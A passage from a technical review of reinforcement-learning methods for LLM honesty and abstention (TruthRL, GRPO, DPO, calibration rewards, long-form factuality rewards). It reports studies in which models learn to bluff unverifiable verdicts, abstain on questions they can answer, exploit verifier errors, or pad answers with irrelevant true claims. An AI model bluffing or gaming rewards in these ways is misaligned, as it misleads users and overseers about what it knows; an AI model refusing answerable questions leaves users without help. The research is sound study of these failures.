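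On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got about 398 of every 1,000 questions wrong before TruthRL training. After training, it abstained on 273 questions, including 235 it had previously got wrong. Among the rest, it changed 45 more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, which left 118 errors in 727 answers, or 16.2%. Withholding the original model's 273 least confident answers instead removed 237 errors but corrected none, which left 161, or 22.1%.

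Correct answers rose only from about 602 to 609, because 38 of TruthRL's abstentions replaced correct answers.

The best measure of the starting model's confidence was semantic entropy. To compute it, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, 84.6% of the answers withheld for high semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL's abstentions. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing when to abstain than a threshold applied to the starting model, and its remaining advantage of about five points came from giving better answers.

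This result weakens the claim that TruthRL teaches a model to recognise the boundary of its knowledge, because the starting model's samples already contained that information. Wei and colleagues had seen signs of this when they took majority votes over more and more answers from Llama before TruthRL training, and it hallucinated less and abstained more. TruthRL does let the model say "I don't know" in a single reply, without ten extra samples or a separate program. That still matters for honesty, because it changes what the model tells the user.

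The models had no documents to read, and GRPO can reinforce only answers that a model already produces. More reliable recall is therefore a better explanation for the five points than new facts, as it was for DeepSeekMath. The re-run did not test this directly.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model for correctness alone and used a threshold to decide when it should abstain. With a probe that predicted from the model's activations whether its answer was right, 26.0% of the remaining answers were wrong, against 26.9% for TruthRL at the same coverage. Correctness-only training no longer rewarded the model for saying "I don't know", but its activations still showed signs of when it didn't know. The combined system makes fewer errors, but the model still answers confidently when it doesn't know, and a separate classifier withholds those answers from the user.

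### Other rewards for abstaining

The reward for abstaining sets how sure a model should be before it answers. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is $2p-1$. If the reward for abstaining is $a$, answering is better when $2p-1>a$, or $p>(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values of $a$ on CRAG with documents. The last two columns of the table show correct minus wrong answers, the first with no credit for abstentions and the second with half a point for each.

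| Reward for abstaining | Answer if $p$ exceeds | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, abstention = 0 | Score, abstention = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

TruthRL concludes that the neutral reward gives the best balance. But its main score counts an abstention as 0, just as the neutral reward does, which gives that reward an advantage. If each abstention is worth half a point instead, the positive reward scores higher. That scoring suits a user who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% sure.

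The three models behave in the expected order here, but the reward for "I don't know" does not reliably control how often a model answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained models with the same three values, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings, and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered nearly every question when "I don't know" received a reward of −1, the same as an error. Raising that reward to −0.9 made the share answered drop abruptly, and raising it further changed little.

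In another variant, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question before training began. They labeled a question as unknown if none of the answers was correct, and gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on it. This lowered the main score from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model changed, whereas GRPO's groups always reflect what the model can currently do.

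### Hard questions and a test outside the domain

Wei and colleagues picked out CRAG questions that almost every method failed to answer correctly, so low accuracy on them was guaranteed. On these questions, TruthRL's Llama abstained 84.5% of the time and hallucinated 15.5% of the time, while the models trained by ordinary fine-tuning or with the two-valued reward hallucinated on nearly all of them. TruthRL's overall abstention rate was 24.0%. If the model had abstained at random, its rate on the hard questions would have been about the same as on the rest.

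A second subset contains questions that name the candidate answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which can lead a model to pick one. Hallucination on these questions fell from 39.8% to 16.5% while abstention rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so the improvement came mostly from answering more questions correctly. The percentages are consistent with a set of just 103 questions, which would mean errors fell from 41 to 17.

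Wei and colleagues also tested the same model on GSM8K's school maths problems to see whether the training had damaged other skills. Accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and abstentions rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. R-Tuning made the model decline 91.3% of the problems. The GSM8K result is good evidence that TruthRL did not teach blanket refusal, but weaker evidence that the model's caution transfers to other tasks, because the model already solved most of these problems before the training and the change amounts to a few dozen answers.

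### Offline and online training

An appendix to *TruthRL* compares GRPO with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with documents provided. For questions on which all 256 sampled answers were wrong, each DPO pair had "I don't know" as the preferred response and a wrong answer as the rejected one. For all other questions, the preferred response was a correct answer and the rejected one was a wrong answer. Iterative DPO used new pairs built from the latest model before each round.

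| Training | Correct, CRAG | Wrong, CRAG | Wrong, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 54.1 |
| DPO | 50.5 | 43.7 | 51.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.8 | 40.9 | 48.7 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 56.1 | 39.8 | 45.7 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 57.5 | 29.5 | 31.7 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 52.9 | 33.9 | 42.8 |
| GRPO (TruthRL) | 56.6 | 19.4 | 18.8 |

Fresh preference pairs clearly helped iterative DPO for three rounds. By the third, it was slightly more accurate than TruthRL on CRAG, though it still gave many more wrong answers. The fourth round undid much of the progress. Wei and colleagues conclude that online training is better.

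The DPO and GRPO runs also differed in when their labels rewarded abstention. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time. At least one of 256 samples will be correct about 92% of the time, and the DPO pair then sets a correct answer against a wrong one, with no abstention. TruthRL's reward favours abstention on the same question in almost every group. DPO therefore trained the model to abstain only where it was almost certain to fail, while GRPO trained it to abstain wherever it failed more often than it succeeded. A fair comparison would train DPO on pairs that prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer whenever fewer than half of the samples are correct.

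DPO with this kind of label can also make a model abstain too much. Pan and colleagues trained the same Llama model on pairs that preferred "I don't know" for questions beyond its knowledge, and it abstained too often on one test of known and unknown facts. Its accuracy there was 69.6%, compared with more than 87% for the other methods.

### String matching, model verifiers and three judges

The three-valued reward depends heavily on how answers are checked. When Wei and colleagues used a string-matching rule instead of a language model to verify answers during training, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG's questions and got all of the other 3.6% wrong.

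One example in the paper suggests why. The question is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, and the reference answer is a full sentence saying that she has never won it but has been nominated twice. The model answered 0. A language model can grade this as correct, but a rule that compares strings would probably mark it wrong.

If the checker recognises only a share $s$ of correct answers, the model's apparent success rate is $sp$ instead of $p$, and abstaining is better whenever $sp<0.5$. With $s=0.6$, the model should answer only if it is right at least 83% of the time. With $s$ below 0.5, it should never answer. Under the two-valued reward, the same checker errors would weaken the training signal but could not give abstaining a higher expected reward than answering.

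The model being trained can learn to exploit a model verifier's errors, as it can with any judge. To check the final scores, Wei and colleagues had three large models judge the CRAG answers.

| Judge | Hallucination, before | Hallucination, TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.3 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9 | 18.2 |

The judges' agreement is reassuring, more so than it would be for F-DPO, because these judges had reference answers. All three could still make the same mistake, and some reference answers could be wrong.

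Zhang and colleagues trained with one judge and tested with another from a different developer. On the same kind of task, they compared the test judge's verdicts with human labels for 300 answers, and the two agreed on 91%. Among the 100 answers from TruthRL models, the judge rejected eight correct ones and accepted no wrong ones. It was about equally strict with the untrained models, so leniency towards TruthRL can't explain the lower error rates in the re-run.

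Even a perfect judge of final answers would reward an unsupported answer that happens to be correct. In the Lizzo example, the model found no document saying that she had won the award and concluded that the number must be 0. That answer earns the full reward, although the same reasoning would give a confident wrong answer about any singer whose win was missing from the retrieved pages.

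## When a GRPO reward teaches bluffing or constant abstention

TruthRL gives "I don't know" the same reward whether or not the model could have answered. Other reward schemes also give a fixed reward for one kind of reply without checking it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when GRPO will push a model towards the unchecked reply, and tested their predictions on small models. Depending on which reply goes unchecked, the model can end up making false claims or saying it doesn't know things it does know.

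### A claim that no test can confirm

In the main example, a model reviews a short Python function. It can reply "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function goes wrong. A checker runs the function and a correct reference version on that input, and accepts the counterexample if the results differ. The model can also reply "correct", which tests can't confirm because they can only show that a function is wrong. The reward is therefore $b$ for "correct" on any function, $r$ for "buggy" with a working counterexample, and zero for "buggy" without one.

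One function in the test set should return a term of an arithmetic progression, but the researchers changed a 1 in it to a 2. For the fifth term of a sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 instead of 9. A model gets a reward of $r$ if it finds this input, but if it bluffs by replying "correct", it always gets $b$.

Suppose that $k$ of a group's $n$ replies to a buggy program are bluffs, the rest are attempts at a counterexample, and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The group's average reward is then $[kb+(n-k)pr]/n$. Bottman and Oblomkov subtract this average but do not divide by the standard deviation, so the expected advantages are

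$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}(pr-b).$$

In every group that contains both kinds of reply, training favours the one with the higher average reward, which is $pr$ for an honest attempt and a certain $b$ for a bluff. For one of their models, $p$ was 0.735 and $b$ was 0.3, so $r$ had to exceed 0.41 for training to favour the attempt. With $r=0.388$, an attempt earns 0.285 on average, less than the 0.3 for a bluff.

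### The pull from programs that really are correct

Half of the training programs have no bug, so the right reply to them is "correct". Training on these programs also makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy ones.

Let $h_i$ be the probability that the model calls program $i$ buggy. The expected push from that program's group is proportional to $h_i(1-h_i)$ times the difference in payoff between the two verdicts, which is $p_ir-b$ on a buggy program and $-b$ on a correct one. The factor $h_i(1-h_i)$ is largest when the model is evenly split and zero when it always gives the same verdict.

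Write $W_t$ for the sum of $h_i(1-h_i)$ over the buggy programs, $W_o$ for the same sum over the correct ones, and $\tilde p$ for the success rate weighted by $h_i(1-h_i)$. Let $s$ measure how strongly an update on a correct program moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on another buggy program. The model becomes more likely to call buggy programs buggy when

$$W_t(\tilde p\,r-b)-sW_ob>0.$$

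Dividing by $W_tb$ gives

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa,\qquad \kappa=s\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}.$$

Before reinforcement learning, the same model had $s = 0.89$ and $W_o/W_t = 1.04$, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. The reward for an honest attempt therefore had to be almost twice the reward for a bluff for honesty to rise from the first training step.

Both sides of the inequality change during training. As the model settles on "correct" for the correct programs, the answers within each of their groups stop differing and $\kappa$ falls towards zero, while practice at finding counterexamples raises $\tilde p$. A run just above $pr/b=1$ should therefore drift towards bluffing at first and then recover. A run just below it can still recover if the model's success rate rises enough before it stops making attempts, which is the race in the paper's title.

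The inequality gives only the direction of a small step. It also replaces the many interactions between individual programs with averages, so it is not enough to predict where a run will end.

### What the code models learned

Bottman and Oblomkov fine-tuned two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, to write counterexamples, then trained them with reinforcement learning. They tested the models on 337 buggy programs and 337 correct ones. The table shows the percentage of each kind that the models judged correctly. The ratio uses the value of $p$ measured before reinforcement learning. Each result after reinforcement learning comes from one run of 100 steps, or 200 for Phi at a ratio of 1.25.

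| $pr/b$ | Coder, buggy programs | Coder, correct programs | Phi, buggy programs | Phi, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

At 0.95, both models learned to call almost everything correct. At 1.25, the share of bugs they caught fell to 0% and 7% before partly recovering, which fits the predicted early dip.

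At a ratio of 3, the models caught most of the bugs but labeled only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to updates on buggy programs carrying over to correct ones. Their measurements suggest that this effect outweighs the effect of updates on the correct programs themselves above a ratio of about 2.2.

Raising the reward for the honest verdict therefore stops helping at some point. Averaged over buggy and correct programs, the coder's accuracy was 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. A developer who measured honesty only by bugs caught would choose the ratio of 3, although it made the model less accurate than it was before training. The problem is even clearer in a run on buggy programs alone, where after 30 steps the coder caught every bug but also called every correct program buggy.

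### The checker against a lottery

Most of the evidence comes from a logic task, on which the researchers could run more experiments. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gets facts and rules and has to say whether a given goal follows from them. It receives a reward of $b$ if it claims that the goal follows but gives no valid proof. It receives $r$ only if it says that the goal does not follow and lists everything that does. A checker could verify both verdicts, but the researchers deliberately reward unproved claims to imitate the code task.

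The researchers tested the simple threshold in seven conditions: four versions of the logic task, the two code models, and school mathematics. No run above $pr/b=1$ ended in collapse, but this result is weakened by the definition of collapse, which required the model to give the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. The coder at $pr/b=1.25$ did not meet that definition, even though the share of bugs it caught fell from 66% to 39%.

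The best evidence for the race comes from comparing runs that used the real checker with runs that used a lottery. In the lottery runs, the honest verdict received $r$ at random, with probability equal to the model's original success rate. Its average reward was the same at the start, but getting better at the task did not raise it. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic task, honesty fell in all four runs with the real checker and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate in these runs rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. All four lottery runs ended at 1% honest or less. The two sets of runs differed only in whether the reward depended on the check, so the comparison isolates the effect of that dependence.

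### Generous first, stricter later

The race suggests starting with a reward that favours honest attempts and reducing it once the model gets better at them. On the harder logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model at a ratio of 0.92 from the start. In three runs, its honesty fell to 4–15%, then partly recovered to 20–47% after 160 steps. A model trained first with a generous reward, and then with the same rewards as the first model, stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs and ended at 78–82%.

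The difference is large, but the second model also trained for 200 more steps. Its generous phase rewarded only valid proofs and refutations, with $b=0$. Such a reward is possible on the logic task because a checker can verify both verdicts. On code, it would give no reward for answering "correct", and the model would probably learn to call every program buggy, as it did when it trained only on buggy programs.

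A single run on the easier task used a more practical schedule, starting at a ratio of 3 and later dropping to 0.95, with the checker on throughout. The model stayed at least 89% honest after the drop, whereas the four models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to lows between 6% and 48% before recovering.

### Bluffing or ignorance

A model that labels every program correct might have lost the ability to find bugs. To check for a similar loss on the easier logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the model's activations from before reinforcement learning. The probe predicted with 99% accuracy whether a goal followed from the rules. They applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed into answering that nearly every goal follows.

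The probe still scored a goal that follows higher than one that does not in 92% to 99% of pairs. The models had kept the information they needed to answer honestly, so ignorance alone does not explain their false answers.

It is harder to tell whether the models were lying. The probe's scores for goals that do not follow had shifted so far that, with its original cutoff, it classed 55% to 98% of them as following. Training may have changed what the models represent as true while leaving the two groups distinguishable. Or the probe may partly detect the verdict a model is about to give, since it reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. The result shows that the models still represented the two groups differently, but not that they believed one thing and said another. The researchers did not repeat the test on code.

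### When "I don't know" is the safe choice

The same inequality applies to rewards for abstention, with the roles exchanged. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to all three rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, because it raises the group's average by the same amount. The abstention now earns a certain $b=\lambda$, a correct answer earns $r=1+\lambda$ and a wrong one earns nothing. The condition $pr/b>1$ becomes

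$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is Kalai and colleagues' confidence threshold, except that $p$ is now the model's average accuracy over the training questions. Below the threshold, the model collapses into claiming not to know answers it does know, rather than into bluffing.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on GSM8K's school maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model correctly answered 70.1% of the training problems it attempted, so the predicted penalty threshold is $0.701/0.299\approx2.34$. Before training, it abstained on 2% of the test problems.

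| Penalty $\lambda$ | Accuracy needed | $pr/b$ | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1.90 | 1–3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1.07 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 0.94 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 0.78 | 99% or more |

In the run with a penalty of 2.93, the model's accuracy started below the 75% threshold but passed it within 40 steps, early enough to keep the model from learning to abstain on everything. With the highest penalty, accuracy peaked at about 80%, short of the 90% needed, and the model stopped answering. By the end it abstained even on the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

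That last result shows a risk of using Kalai and colleagues' rule as a reward. A penalty of 9.38 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%, a natural choice for medical or legal questions. A model that followed the rule would still answer the problems it always solves, but the trained model abstained on nearly everything.

### How the reference model loses its hold

In August 2026, Che and colleagues proved that under some conditions the KL penalty cannot prevent constant abstention, even though it is meant to keep the model close to its reference, which answers most questions.

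Suppose the model answers a question with probability $\sigma(v)$ and abstains otherwise, and let $v_0$ be the reference model's value of $v$. Answering earns $m=p-(1-p)\lambda$ on average, and abstaining earns 0. The derivative of the training objective with respect to $v$ is

$$\sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The first term in the square brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty. Both are multiplied by $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which approaches zero as the model stops answering.

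For example, suppose the penalty is 4 and the model gets a question right 95% of the time, so that $m=0.75$. If the model answers half the time, the reward pushes it towards answering with a strength of 0.19. If training on other questions has cut its probability of answering to 0.1%, the push is only 0.00075. With $\beta=0.01$ and a reference model that answers 88% of the time, the KL penalty adds another 0.00009. The model therefore gets almost no push to start answering again, even though it should answer this question.

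The KL penalty for abstaining on every question is also small. With the same reference model, it is $0.01\times\log(1/0.12)$, or about 0.02 points per question. If the model's average accuracy is 60% and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4, answering loses one point per question on average.

The proof requires that answering everything loses points on average, and that questions share the part of the model that decides whether to answer. If every question had its own $v$, training would approach the right policy for each one as $\beta$ shrank. Hard questions can make the model abstain on easy ones only because the decision is partly shared, much as correct programs affected the verdict on buggy ones.

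Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of general-knowledge questions on which answering everything lost points. They tracked 500 separate questions the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

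A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but began answering again after more than 6,000. Few developers would have waited that long.

These runs show the mechanism clearly, but under conditions that favoured it. The researchers chose a training mixture that would cause the collapse, and they made the model's first token determine whether it answered or abstained. They also used a relative of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

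GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation causes a different problem, which they derived mathematically and checked on a small decision layer attached to the model. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has an advantage of $-\sqrt7\approx-2.65$, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. If the one answer is correct instead, its advantage is +2.65. Once answers are rare, every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and GRPO favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time. A developer who had chosen a penalty of 9 to require 90% accuracy would be training the model to answer questions it gets right only 60% of the time.

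### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Che and colleagues propose to fix this by removing abstention from training. The model always answers and states how confident it is, and after training the developer withholds answers below a confidence threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already trained models in much this way, using a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting.

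If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2.$$

At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns $1-0.01=0.99$ and a wrong one earns $-0.81$. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only $0.01$.

To see why this encourages accurate confidence, let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2.$$

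The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best confidence to state is exactly $p$. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.27 if it states 90%. Substituting $q=p$ reduces the expected reward to $p^2$, which rises with $p$. Giving a worse answer therefore lowers the highest expected reward the model can get, even if it makes the model's confidence easier to get right.

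Other scores can give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. The logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, has the same problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence then earns 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns $-0.07$ on average.

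Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table also gives averages for six datasets not used in training. The third row adds a second model, trained to estimate whether the first model's answers are right.

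| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After the model was trained only for correctness, its accuracy and calibration error added up to 1.00 on both kinds of test, which suggests that it expressed almost complete certainty in every answer. On HotpotQA, the Brier term removed nearly all of that overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point.

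The error on unfamiliar datasets was still 0.21, not much better than the separate classifier's 0.24. The combined reward has the practical advantage of needing only one model, which states its confidence in its reply.

The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty. Asking the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving this analysis out of the other model's replies raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

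The model was well calibrated, but its confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one only 69% of the time. The model still answered about 38% of the questions incorrectly. Whether those answers count as hallucinations depends on their stated confidence, because a claim made with 20% confidence is hardly stated as fact. A benchmark that ignores stated confidence would show no improvement.

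Che and colleagues suggest giving correctness more weight. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003 to the expected reward, which does little to encourage improvement on very hard questions. Doubling the reward for correctness increases that gain to 0.0103.

With this change, their 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of questions above the confidence cutoff to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But they read the confidence from the model's activations and did not test whether the model could state it in words. If it can't, the method makes the whole system more cautious without making the model's statements more honest.

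### Adjusting the credit for abstention

TIAR (Pan et al., May 2026) keeps "I don't know" as an option and adjusts that response's advantage for each question. It calculates the usual advantages from TruthRL's three-valued reward, then adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group's attempted answers that are correct.

Suppose a group has one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The usual advantage is +2.12 for the correct answer and +0.71 for each abstention. Since $\hat p$ is 1/6, TIAR adds 0.67 to the advantage of each abstention, raising it to +1.37. If the group instead had five correct answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, TIAR would lower the advantage of each abstention from −0.71 to −1.37.

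Changing the reward itself would be simpler, but it would also change the average and standard deviation of the whole group's rewards. In the first example, a reward of 0.67 for each abstention would cut the correct answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54, in a group where correct answers are rare and most useful. When Pan and colleagues tried this, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points compared with the ordinary three-valued reward.

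The three-valued reward treats all questions as equally difficult, as the TIAR paper argues, but the advantages do not. TIAR's adjustment always has the same sign as the advantage an abstention already gets, so it only strengthens the existing signal.

The measured benefit is correspondingly small. The researchers trained on TruthRL's questions for 20 steps and tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should often decline. Their main score combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions the model declined. TIAR beat the three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets, a result at least that good would occur about 36% of the time if each dataset were decided by a coin toss. Accuracy was almost unchanged.

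The claim that TIAR scored best in five of six categories also needs caution. A category counts if, with either of two models, TIAR came first or tied for first on the one dataset chosen for that category. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone, TIAR came first or tied for first in only two categories. Each result comes from a single training run, and the same Llama model was the judge in both training and testing.

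An adjustment of 0.3 times the usual size gave worse results than no adjustment, while one of 0.5 times did well. This irregular pattern could just be variation between runs.

### Why the three-valued reward often worked

TruthRL reduced wrong answers without making its models refuse everything. Che and colleagues consider this consistent with their own findings, because TruthRL used a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. With that penalty, answering loses points on average only if the model is wrong more often than right, and GRPO's tendency to treat every penalty as 1 does no harm. When given documents, TruthRL's Llama model was right slightly more often than wrong even before training, so answering already earned points on average.

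Its Qwen model is harder to explain with the theory. Before training, the model was wrong far more often than right when it had no documents. If the training questions were about as hard, the conditions for collapse were nearly met, yet the trained model still answered almost a third of the questions. The model could abstain in its own words instead of choosing with its first token, and Che and colleagues have not tested their theory on free-form refusals.

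One of TruthRL's runs did collapse, probably because its string-matching checker rejected many correct answers. A developer could look for this problem before training by running the actual checker on a sample of the model's answers, as Bottman and Oblomkov did to measure $p$.

Dividing by the standard deviation may also explain why, in Zhang and colleagues' re-run of TruthRL, raising the reward for "I don't know" just above the reward for an error had an abrupt effect, while raising it further did little. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, a reward of −0.9 gives the abstention an advantage of 2.65, the same as a reward of 0 would. On questions that the model never answers correctly, the size of the gap between the two rewards doesn't change the advantages, as long as abstaining earns more than an error.

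## GRPO for long factual answers

TruthRL's reward depends on a checker that can mark a whole answer as right, wrong or "I don't know". A biography usually mixes true claims, false claims and claims the checker can't verify, but GRPO uses a single score for the whole text. Every token receives the same advantage, so if a biography scores above its group's average, training makes its false claims more likely along with its true ones.

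The table compares two invented biographies of the same person.

| | Short biography | Long biography |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 9 of 10 | 24 of 30 |
| Unsupported claims | 1 | 6 |
| Precision | 90% | 80% |
| VeriScore's $F_1@K$, with $K=20$ | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Precision, the share of claims that a source supports, favours the short biography. VeriScore's formula favours the long one because it also rewards completeness.

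As with FActScore, a model can raise its precision by saying less. It could also raise it by adding ten true statements about the history of the person's home town to the long biography, which would then have 34 supported claims out of 40, a precision of 85%. VeriScore's formula doesn't penalize this padding, because the $F_1$ score also rises, to 0.92.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

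Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw such padding in their early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, admitted that it had few details, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. The reward they designed in response, first released in August 2025, has three terms:

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}\{y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\}.$$

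$S$ is the number of claims in the answer that VeriScore marks as supported, and $T$ is the total number of claims. The last term equals $\mu$ if a judge model prefers the answer $y$ to a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This also discourages extreme brevity, since a single true claim scores 0.5 and fifty score 0.98. The second term rewards detail, with each extra claim adding less than the one before. The third favours relevant answers. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether that answer or the trained model's is better.

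The weights determine which of the invented biographies scores higher. The first term gives the short one 0.82 and the long one 0.77. The detail term puts the long one ahead only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.05. With $\mu=0.1$, the judge can also reverse the order by preferring only the long biography to the reference.

For an obscure person, the reward gives a higher score to a mostly false biography than to "I don't know". Abstaining makes no claims to check, so it earns 0, or 0.1 if the judge prefers it. A biography with 4 true claims and 16 false ones earns 0.19 from the first term alone.

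### DPO and GRPO from the same fine-tuned model

Chen and colleagues had Llama 4 write about 7,000 factual questions. For each of 3,000 questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten answers with reasoning, and the answer with the highest precision became a fine-tuning example. The researchers used the remaining questions for DPO and GRPO.

For DPO, the researchers again sampled ten answers to each question and paired the two with the largest gap in precision. They kept a pair only if the gap exceeded 10 percentage points and the lengths were within about 10% of each other, so that the model wouldn't just learn to prefer short answers. This left 3,700 pairs. For GRPO, the model wrote four new answers to each question during training. The researchers subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward but did not divide by the standard deviation.

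The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the starting model's. All the GRPO runs used the precision term.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
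| GRPO with detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO with relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO with both ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO with both ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The paper's main model was trained for precision and relevance, without the detail term. Its unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer while its supported claims increased, so brevity can't explain the improvement.

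The model rewarded for precision and detail but not relevance had the highest precision but the lowest win rate. The researchers found that its answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A developer who tracked only precision and the number of supported claims would have chosen this model over the main one.

DPO and the main GRPO model had almost the same precision, but GRPO's win rate was about 17 points higher. Chen and colleagues credit both the fuller reward and the online training. The precision-only GRPO run helps separate these effects, because DPO's pairs also ignored relevance. That run beat DPO by about 6 points, and adding the judge raised the win rate by another 11. DPO on pairs ranked by the full reward would have been a fairer comparison.

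### Rewarding only answers that nothing contradicts

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a simpler reward. The researchers collect up to ten web pages for each training question. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, compares the model's whole answer with passages from those pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Both invented biographies would get 0 if the pages contradicted one claim in each, but 1 if the pages merely failed to mention the unsupported claims.

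This reward gives no credit for detail and makes long answers risky. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being contradicted by the pages, a ten-claim answer earns the reward 60% of the time and a thirty-claim answer 21% of the time. Only the KL penalty keeps the model's answers from becoming short. In one test, answers became brief and uninformative with a penalty weight of $\beta=0.001$ but not with $\beta=0.003$. The main 8-billion-parameter model used the lower value without this problem, so the weight needed seems to vary.

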